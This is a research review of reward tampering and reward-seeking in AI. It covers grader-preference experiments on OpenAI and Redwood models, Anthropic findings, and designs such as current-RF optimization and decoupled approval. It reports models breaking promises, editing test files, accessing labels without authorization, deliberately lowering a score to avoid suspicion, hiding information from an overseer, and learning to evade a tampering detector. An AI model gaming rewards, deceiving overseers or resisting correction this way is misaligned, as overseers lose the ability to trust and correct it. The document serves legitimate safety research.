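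Models sometimes recognize a test when the prompt states the grader's preference. One model said it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained models on fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences swapped. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference. They didn't describe how AI models behaved, so that the trained models couldn't simply imitate that behavior.

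The documents had to set two parties against each other. In earlier trials, which changed only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the other parties shared it. With two opposed parties, the researchers could measure the grader's influence as

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the style) − logit(rate when the other party favours it),

where "rate" is how often the model uses the style, and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit prevents the measure from shrinking merely because a rate is already near 0 or 1. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

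To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please a known party. The method usually identified that party correctly. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well.

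They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that contained no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less, which suggests that the models became more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but uneven on some other tasks.

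Another test was about honesty. To get the access it needed for a programming job, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
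|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested whether a model would falsify regulatory reports. The absolute rates are less informative than the change between checkpoints, because the documents changed more than the belief they were meant to change. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the same checkpoint did before it was given any documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The evidence for an increase during training also comes from a single training run.

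None of this behaviour is tampering, since a model that breaks a promise or changes its quotation marks does not alter the reward process. The study's closest cases to tampering involve two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on programming problems, and both learned to modify the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's preference affected how these models built lists in code. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

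In gpt-oss-120b, learning to tamper seems to have come with a wider tendency to please the grader, since a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why the model also adopted the grader's taste in code. Kimi changed much less, which suggests that a model can learn similar tampering without much of that tendency. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the result doesn't prove that the model edited the tests to please the grader.

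The study's notion of reward-seeking is also broader than the pursuit of observed reward, since it includes pleasing evaluators and monitors outside training. It doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. Both would follow the grader in these tests, but the second would have no reason to do so once the grader could no longer affect whether it was modified.

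### Signs of the grader inside Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for reward-seeking in what its models write and in their internal activity, and Højmark and colleagues summarize findings from its 2026 system cards. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

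Anthropic found that the internal representations of another model, Claude Fable 5, distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder ones, and that this distinction grew stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The last result is causal evidence that the model used information about the grader to earn reward. It doesn't show the model's final aim, because knowing what a grader checks also helps a model whose only aim is to do the task as specified.

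An incident with Claude Mythos Preview is similarly hard to interpret. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was clearly thinking about how others would judge its work, but a reward maximizer would give up part of its score only if it expected to lose more by being discovered.

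A model may also cheat because of what it has learned about models like itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. This training could make the models hack either more or less. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that the amount of cheating can change without any reward for cheating.

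### Cutting the link between tampering and reward

A more direct experiment on motive would take a model that has learned to rewrite its tests, stop training it, and then change whether it believes the rewriting would be rewarded. If training continued after the edits no longer raised the reward, even a mere habit might fade, so the result would not reveal the motive. The experiment has to change the model's beliefs because the model receives no reward once training stops. Documents like those in the grader study could convince one copy of the model that edited tests still determine the reward and another that a protected copy of the tests now does.

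A third condition would help distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that seeks to pass tests. In this condition, the model learns that a separate ratings file, which it can also edit, determines its reward. The table shows what to expect from each motive, assuming the problems are hard enough to make cheating attractive.

| What the model believes | Habit of editing tests | Aim of passing visible tests | Aim of getting reward |
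|---|---|---|---|
| The visible tests set the reward | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |
| A protected copy sets the reward | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Leaves the tests alone |
| An editable ratings file sets the reward | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the ratings |

The researchers could test whether a model makes its usual edit out of habit or to pass the visible tests. They would make that edit useless and provide a different setting that makes every test pass. The model would keep making the usual edit if it acted only from habit, but would change the setting if it were trying to pass the tests.

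The strongest evidence of reward-seeking would be a model editing the ratings file, because training never reinforced that behavior and it has no apparent benefit except reward. If a model merely stops editing the tests when a protected copy sets the reward, it may have taken the protection as a sign that it shouldn't touch them. A model that left the ratings alone might still be pursuing reward but have forgotten which file set it. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents during complex tasks, so the researchers would also have to check that the model remembered.

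## How does optimizing the current reward function remove the incentive?

A standard reinforcement learning agent can gain by altering its reward function because the altered function will compute its later rewards. Designers can remove this gain by having the agent evaluate every predicted future with its current reward function. A plan then gains no value from changing the function to give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function.

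The idea comes from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine will rewrite its utility function only if it can prove that the change is useful "according to the present utility function". A new function that gave everything the maximum score would fail this test, because a program that adopted it would no longer have a reason to do what the present function rewards.

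### The change to the objective

Suppose an agent is choosing its action at time k in an episode of m states. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The standard agent and the current-RF agent differ only in the reward parameter they use. The standard agent scores each state by the reward function that will be in force when it gets there, while the current-RF agent scores every state by the current parameter, Θₖ. Θₖ is already set when the agent chooses Aₖ, so no path leads from the action to Θₖ, and the agent cannot change it even if a different value might let it do better.

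On the board with reward tiles, the correct weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent could switch the rock weight to +1 and fill the goal area with the diamond and both rocks. A standard agent values this future at 3 per step, while a current-RF agent that still has the correct weights values it at −1.

A designer might prefer the agent to use its first reward function, Θ₁, throughout the episode. The agent would then have to remember Θ₁, and its memory can change like other parts of the world. In practice it would maximize its current memory of Θ₁, so Everitt and colleagues analyse this design in much the same way as an agent that optimizes its current reward function.

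### Why the agent has to query its reward function

A standard agent receives a reward for each state it visits and doesn't need access to the function that computes it. A current-RF agent has to score states it has only predicted, so it must be able to run the reward function on them. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. On the board, the designer can provide it by giving the agent the reward formula and the locations of the tiles that hold the weights.

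The agent can usually call the program that computes its reward, but it also has to supply input in a form the program can use. If the program takes camera images, the agent has to predict camera images. Alternatively, the designers can train the reward function on the agent's internal representation of the world.

Learning to predict the next state is harmless, but the incentive to tamper returns if the agent also learns its rewards from the observed signal, as many agents that plan ahead do. Suppose an agent crosses the rock tile by accident a few times and then earns reward for pushing rocks into the goal area. An accurate model of the observed reward will now predict 3 per step for switching the weight and delivering everything. An agent that plans with this model will head for the tile, and a more accurate model will only make the agent more certain of the gain. The current reward function,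 applied to the same predicted board, returns −1.

In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues write that most model-based planning algorithms could become current-RF optimizers fairly easily. They expect the change to be harder for model-free algorithms, which don't predict future states that the current reward function could evaluate.

### What should the agent assume about its later actions?

At each step, a current-RF agent adopts the reward function in force at that time, so its behaviour can be inconsistent over time. If the function rewards both rocks and diamonds at first and later only diamonds, the agent may spend the first half of the episode bringing rocks in and the second half taking them out to make room.

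Everitt and colleagues therefore treat each action as the choice of a separate agent with its own reward function. Agent 1 chooses A₁ according to Θ₁, agent 2 chooses A₂ according to Θ₂, and so on. The designer has to decide what agent 1 should assume about agent 2.

A TI-considering agent correctly assumes that agent 2 will follow Θ₂. It plans by backward induction, starting from the last action of the episode. For every combination of state and reward parameter, it finds the last action that is best according to that parameter. It then finds the best action one step earlier, given those last actions, and continues back to the present.

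Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function (Claim 2). The path is A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where agent 1 computes R₃ with Θ₁. The agent gets no reward from Θ₂ itself, but a changed reward function would lead its later self to choose actions that are worse according to Θ₁.

Omohundro had made the same argument informally in *The basic AI drives* (2008). A page on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The page also describes a few exceptions, in which the system still judges the change by the goals it already has. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one that faces destruction might accept a change that preserves some of its goals.

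Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it would have at that time will use the command, because doing so secures the highest possible total.

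An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function will not use the command if it foresees that doing so would make it stop trying to win. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

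A TI-ignoring agent instead plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It compares policies by the reward they would earn under Θₖ, picks the best and takes that policy's first action. At the next step it does the same with whatever reward function it then has. In the diagram of the agent's assumptions, A₂ no longer depends on Θ₂, so no path leads from Θ₂ to any reward that agent 1 counts. The agent therefore has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function (Claim 3). Its assumption about its later actions is false whenever the function changes, and the designer has to keep the agent from learning this.

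The learning algorithm may affect which type of agent a designer gets. SARSA values an action partly by what the agent actually does next, which reflects any change to its reward function. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if the agent doesn't take it. Everitt and colleagues, following Orseau and Armstrong, suggest that SARSA may naturally produce TI-considering agents and Q-learning TI-ignoring ones.

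### Both agents on the board with reward tiles

Suppose the weights start out correct, the episode has 20 states, and the shortest route for delivering the diamond crosses the tile that switches the rock weight. The diamond is in the goal area from the eighth state if the agent takes this route, and from the tenth if it walks around the tile. Once the rock weight has switched, the agent will also deliver the rocks, one in the twelfth state and the other in the sixteenth. The table shows how each type of agent values the two routes.

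| Agent | Round the tile | Over the tile | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 27 | Over |
| TI-considering | 11 | −1 | Round |
| TI-ignoring | 11 | 13 | Over |

The standard agent counts the rocks at their new weight. On the route over the tile, it expects a reward of 1 per step for four steps, 2 per step for the next four and 3 per step for the last five, for a total of 27. The TI-considering agent expects the same events but counts each rock as −1, so its total is 4 + 0 − 5 = −1. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't expect to deliver any rocks. It predicts 13 steps with only the diamond in the goal area and takes the route over the tile because that route is two steps shorter.

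The TI-ignoring agent's prediction is wrong because, after crossing the tile, it has a function that rewards rocks, and it delivers them. The user ends up with the −1 that the TI-considering agent predicted. The TI-ignoring agent has changed its reward function without any incentive to. If the tile were two steps off the shortest path, only the standard agent would go to it.

The comparison changes if the designer mixed up the signs of the weights and a visit to the user corrects both. A TI-considering agent predicts that after a visit it would deliver the diamond, which the mistaken function values at −1 per step, instead of the two rocks, which the function values at 2. In a long episode, it will therefore walk a long way to avoid the user. Unlike a standard agent, it has no incentive to switch the diamond weight.

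The TI-ignoring agent neither seeks nor avoids the user. If the user's tile is on its way to the rocks, it walks over the tile and tries to deliver the diamond from the next step on. Otherwise it delivers the rocks, which leaves the user 2 worse off per step.

### What Claim 3 assumes

Everitt and colleagues' result for TI-ignoring agents depends on three assumptions about the reward function, and each can fail.

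The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A reward program that runs on the robot's own battery doesn't meet this condition. A simpler program would leave more power for moving diamonds, so even a TI-ignoring robot would have a reason to simplify it. In the diagram, this effect is an arrow from Θ₂ to S₃, which creates a new path to reward.

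The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that a later function can't teach the agent anything that would help it score well by the current one. Suppose a user who has seen where the diamonds are changes the function to reward the agent for entering the north room. The agent can infer that the diamonds are there, which is useful even by the old function, so it would gain by prompting the user to make more such changes. In this case, the information link from Θ₂ to A₂ matters even for an agent that expects its aims to stay the same.

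Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning that the current reward function scores a future by its state Sₜ alone, and not by the reward function that will be in force then. This fails if the function gives a bonus whenever the file of weights contains two positive numbers, because the current function then rewards a future edit to the weights. A designer could also break the assumption on purpose by penalizing every change to the function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider such penalties unnecessary for an agent that foresees the effects of its modifications. They add that some changes are useful, such as one that makes the agent's code run faster, and that it would be hard for a designer to allow only those.

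### Asking the fool

The August 2019 version of the tampering paper gives a numerical example with the expert and the fool. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and the fool always answers "rocks". In each of two turns, the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, collect a rock or look for a diamond. Collecting a rock always succeeds, but looking for a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each state in which it has just collected the item named in the latest feedback, and 0 otherwise.

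The user wants diamonds, and the agent starts out with that answer from the expert. For every agent design in the example, looking for diamonds on both turns gives an expected reward of 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The agent could instead ask the fool and then collect a rock.

A standard agent scores the last state by the latest feedback, which by then is the fool's. It expects a total reward of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 from the plan of asking the fool, so it asks. A TI-ignoring agent scores the rock by the feedback it has now, which rewards diamonds. The same plan is worth 0 to it, so it looks for diamonds.

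The standard agent gains more from asking the fool as the episode gets longer. In an episode of m states, it gets a reward of 0.25(m − 1) on average from looking for diamonds and m − 2 from asking the fool. With 20 states, looking for diamonds brings 4.75 and asking the fool brings 18. The TI-ignoring agent values asking the fool at 0, however long the episode.

### Correction, accidents and irreversible acts

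A TI-considering agent gains nothing from inflating its reward, but it may resist correction. In a variant of the gridworld with the expert and the fool, both chase the agent to give it feedback. The agent runs from both, because either might change its reward function. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that one's reward function and from then on runs only from the other.

For TI-considering agents, optimizing the current reward function removes one motive for tampering but leaves the motive to escape correction, which can itself be tampering. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out two similar problems. If the designers intend the agent to refine its initial utility function as it learns, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

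A TI-considering agent's motive to preserve its reward function is useful when the function is right, because the agent will guard it against hackers and accidents, whereas a TI-ignoring agent will let a stranger rewrite its function. An agent that protects its function from everyone except its user needs some way to tell the user's changes from all others.

Soares and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish weak and strong corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective, and TI-ignoring agents are corrigible in this sense. A strongly corrigible agent also has incentives to keep the user able to correct it, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected. TI-ignoring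 agents generally lack both of these additional incentives.

Suppose such an agent can start a diamond-making machine that nobody will be able to stop. Its current reward function gives reward for every diamond. The agent predicts that the user will want no more after the first million and will try to change the function. It starts the machine anyway, because the current function also rewards the later diamonds. When the user changes the function, the agent accepts the change, but the machine keeps running.

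Designers can try to add the missing caution through the reward function. In the 20-state example, the TI-ignoring agent expects to gain 2 by crossing the rock tile, so a penalty of more than 2 for stepping on it would keep the agent off. This works when the designer knows which tiles are dangerous. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether designers can reliably specify such penalties for more complex environments.

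When a user trains the reward function while the agent operates, Everitt and colleagues find the choice between the two designs easy. They recommend a TI-ignoring agent, because an agent that preserves its reward function would defeat the purpose of the training. A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to how the function changes, so it won't seek out either correct or incorrect feedback. Its designers therefore have to ensure that it is much more likely to encounter correct feedback. They also have to train the reward model well enough, before the agent becomes very capable, that it gives a low score to any plan that would take control away from the user.

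Neither design prevents reward gaming, because the agent can still get reward by exploiting loopholes already in the current reward function. The agent can also still fool its sensors, the problem that belief-based rewards address.

### Learning a reward function that the agent can't influence

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that have a reason to seek correction. In direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ∗), without observing Θ∗. It treats the user's feedback as evidence about Θ∗ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

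Such an agent can't expect to push its beliefs in a direction it likes. Suppose it is 50 per cent sure that the user wants rocks. If it asks the expert, its belief will move to either 0 or 100 per cent, with equal probability, so the average stays at 50. If it asks the fool, who gives the same answer whatever the user wants, its belief doesn't move. Only the expert can help it decide which objects to deliver. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make the feedback more informative about what the user wants (Claim 4).

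Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the general property behind this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's experience serves only as evidence of those facts. Let P(R | μ) be the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ. After any history h of actions and observations, the agent's belief must then be

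P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The paper also defines unriggability, a weaker property than uninfluenceability. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent will learn, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every policy.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent doesn't affect the answer. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50 per cent whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree,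 the child's choice of parent decides the career.

Unriggability alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn reward for losing instead. The probability that it will earn reward for a white victory is 50 per cent either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey compared an uninfluenceable process to a medical treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one to a treatment that has no effect on average.

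Armstrong, Leike and colleagues tested the parents example with Q-learning on a small board. Taking the money is worth 10 to a banker, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The father stands one square from the agent and the mother two. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with an agent that maximizes the reward for whichever career the mother would name if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The table shows the true value of the policy each agent learned.

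| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Agent that follows the mother's hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely, independent | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Each equally likely, always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because its reward function changes only once she has spoken. Going straight to the money would have been better for a banker and no worse for a doctor. In the second row, the agent avoids both parents. Until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of banker and doctor, which values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer half the time.

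The better agent in this experiment uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward function placed in an envelope. An agent that has to maximize whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. It gains nothing by doing this if it has to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on.

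In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, the fixed policy could stay in the left half of the board, which contains only the expert. The agent may then visit the fool, but it disregards the fool's answer because it knows that the fixed policy would not have made the visit. Its only reason to influence the real feedback is to learn more about what the hypothetical feedback would have been (Claim 5). In the example with three states, this agent, the direct-learning agent and the TI-ignoring agent all value the fool's plan at 0.

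These designs need more from the designer than current-RF optimization does. For direct learning, the designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and the situation in which the user gave it. The agent can't learn this from data because it never observes Θ∗. If the designer gives the fool's answers the same credibility as the expert's, the agent may ask both and average their answers. An agent with a counterfactual reward function needs a policy that the designer knows to be safe, such as one trained to modest ability in a sealed simulation, and a causal model good enough to work out what would have happened under that policy. The agent can then take the hypothetical feedback at face value, because the safe policy wouldn't have tampered with it.

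Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to decide a lot in advance. Even a simple rule such as following the mother's answer requires them to define what counts as the mother and as asking her.

Everitt and colleagues propose a partial solution to this. A direct-learning agent could be TI-ignoring only about its assumptions about how reliable each kind of feedback is. It would still want to learn what the user wants, and it would not resist a user who corrected those assumptions. But it would also have no reason to stop anyone else from changing them.

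## Have the designs been tested, and would they have prevented the recorded cases?

Everitt and colleagues analysed their designs theoretically. They wanted later work to develop practical algorithms and run experiments in settings where tampering is possible. Researchers have run several such experiments, some before 2021, but mostly in small simulated worlds and mostly on methods related to current-RF optimization.

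### Decoupled approval in REALab

In REALab, a simulated world where the distance between two blocks stores the reward, the agent's main task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The agent can also push the blocks. Kumar and colleagues explain that moving one block corrupts only the next reward reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading after that.

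In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the value written to the blocks and the value read from them ever differed by more than 10. The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples.

Other agents learned from approval. A supervisor rates each action by its long-term usefulness, and the agent maximizes only the next rating. Such an agent has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. But when its route to the apples passed one, it picked up the block because this raised the next rating.

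Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and an act of tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent rated on the action it carries out gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers on a fifth of its steps, its ratings rise by 2 on average, whichever action is rated. It then gets an average of 3 for working and 2 for tampering, so it learns to work.

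In the general case, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the true rating and c the corruption caused by the action it takes. The expected policy gradient update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out. The table shows the results.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
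|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate of accidental bumps. The best decoupled agent matched that rate.

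Punishing the tampering that a detector catches can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent held out for validation. But an agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues' proof assumes that an act of tampering raises all ratings equally, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can raise its own rating, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. The supervisor in the experiment was also unusually good because it was a network taken from the agent with the secure channel, so it could already do the task.

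The method resembles current-RF optimization because in both, an act of tampering can't improve the score that the act receives. A current-RF agent prevents this by scoring imagined futures, and a decoupled agent does so by asking for feedback on actions it doesn't necessarily take.

### Which algorithms ignore interference?

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if nothing will change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues suggested that some common algorithms may behave this way without being designed to. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested the idea for agents whose actions are sometimes overridden.

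In one environment, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. In the real task, honest work earns a reward of 2 and exploiting a flaw earns 3. In the simulation, the same actions earn 0 and 1. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the task it didn't choose.

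Another environment had an off switch that the agent could disable, and a further one had a bottle of whisky that earned a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under supervision | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters the real task, would exploit both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same | −2.6 | No | Yes |
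| Empirical Sarsa | Hides in the simulation and exploits it | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in the simulation, exploits the real task | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The average rewards follow from the pay-offs, without discounting. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same behaviour under supervision. Evolution strategies, which keep whatever policy earns the most reward, learned to deceive the supervisor. Q-learning never adapted to the supervisor, which made the flaw in the reward obvious.

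The two versions of Sarsa differ in which next action they use to estimate an action's value. Empirical Sarsa uses the one that was actually carried out, and Virtual Sarsa uses the one its policy would have chosen. According to an earlier explanation, algorithms ignore interference if they learn about a policy other than the one they follow. Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interference, so the explanation was wrong.

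This supports the suggestion about TI-ignoring agents only indirectly, because no agent's reward function changed in these experiments. Ignoring interference also wouldn't be enough to prevent tampering, because a Q-learning agent that stumbles on a reward tile still learns from the higher reward that follows. The whisky example shows a drawback of the property, since an agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself.

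### Blocking the camera

*MONA*, the 2025 proposal to train each step only on its own reward and an overseer's approval, includes an experiment in which an agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole on a small board. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent receives 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole, which increases its total reward as long as the detour takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

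Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but the agent that optimized a single step didn't. The single-step agent needed a fairly accurate approval signal to do the task at all. The camera ends the episode rather than computing the reward, so blocking it is input tampering only if stopping the agent counts as part of the reward process.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and poor programs that scored highly. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Writing trivial tests comes close to reward function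 tampering, because the tests compute the later reward and the designers relied on them to represent the problem.

The method works against plans in which an early step sets up a later reward. It doesn't help if tampering increases reward within the same step, and it stops working if approval depends on what happens after the step. In a third experiment, on loan applications, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the agent's summary, and the agent again learned to hide forbidden information in the summary.

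### Judging each lesson by current values

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent much closer to current-RF optimization. They write that earlier work had discussed the idea but had not tested it in practice. Their agent treats every new experience as a possible change to itself and checks whether the change is desirable by its current values.

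1. Before the main training, the agent learns from data that contain no reward hacking. It learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward from then on.
2. It acts, and records the state, its action, the reward and the next state.
3. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, it stores the record.
4. If not, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for equally long, one with the new record and one without.
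5. It tries out both copies' policies, in the environment or in a model of it, and scores them by its current reward model R and value function Q. For a run of n steps, the score is R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ, where γ is the discount factor.
6. If the copy trained with the record scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the record. Otherwise it discards the record and restarts the episode.

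After each step, the agent trains on a sample of its stored records. The reward model can therefore change, but unexpected rewards affect it only if they have passed the check.

The long forecast in the fourth step is essential. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, the check often failed because one update hardly changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the reward model and value function already favour the hack.

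The agent also uses the forecast to separate harmful surprises from useful ones. On one board, the agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives an unexpected 5 points. A copy that learns from this reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. The current reward model scores that behaviour poorly, so the agent discards the record. In another version, the 5 points are where they don't interfere with the task, and the agent accepts them. An agent that discarded every surprising reward never reached the best performance.

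Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the agent's score for each copy is within ε of the copy's true performance, the agent rejects any record that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, compared with training without that record. This limits the harm from any one record, but not the total harm from many records that each do a little.

They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, ten times each. They compared it with an ordinary learner, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after its initial training. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while the new agent performed about as well as the oracle on all seven tasks. The table's classification of the hacks by the 2021 definitions is an inference. The last column covers a simpler agent that never changed its initial reward model and accepted every record.

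| Task | Hack | Closest category | Did a frozen reward model match the oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | Press a cell that pays 5 by mistake | Gaming | Yes |
| Absent supervisor | Take a forbidden short cut when unwatched | Gaming | No |
| Tomato watering | Use a bucket that makes all tomatoes look watered | Input tampering | No |
| Rocks and diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 | Reward function tampering | Yes |
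| Robot arm | Hold a position that acts as a hidden button, for 50 points | Reward function tampering | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | Hit the ground hard enough to saturate a motion sensor | Input tampering | Yes |
| Running robot | Run with the front so low that a speed sensor fails | Input tampering | Yes |

The last column makes the result less impressive, because on five tasks, including both cases of reward function tampering, a reward model learned from clean data and never updated was enough. This is the design in which an agent uses its first reward function throughout. The elaborate check was clearly worth the added complexity only on the absent supervisor task, where the frozen model misjudged the forbidden cell and performance collapsed. In one run with the four-legged robot, the agent also found errors in the frozen model and exploited them.

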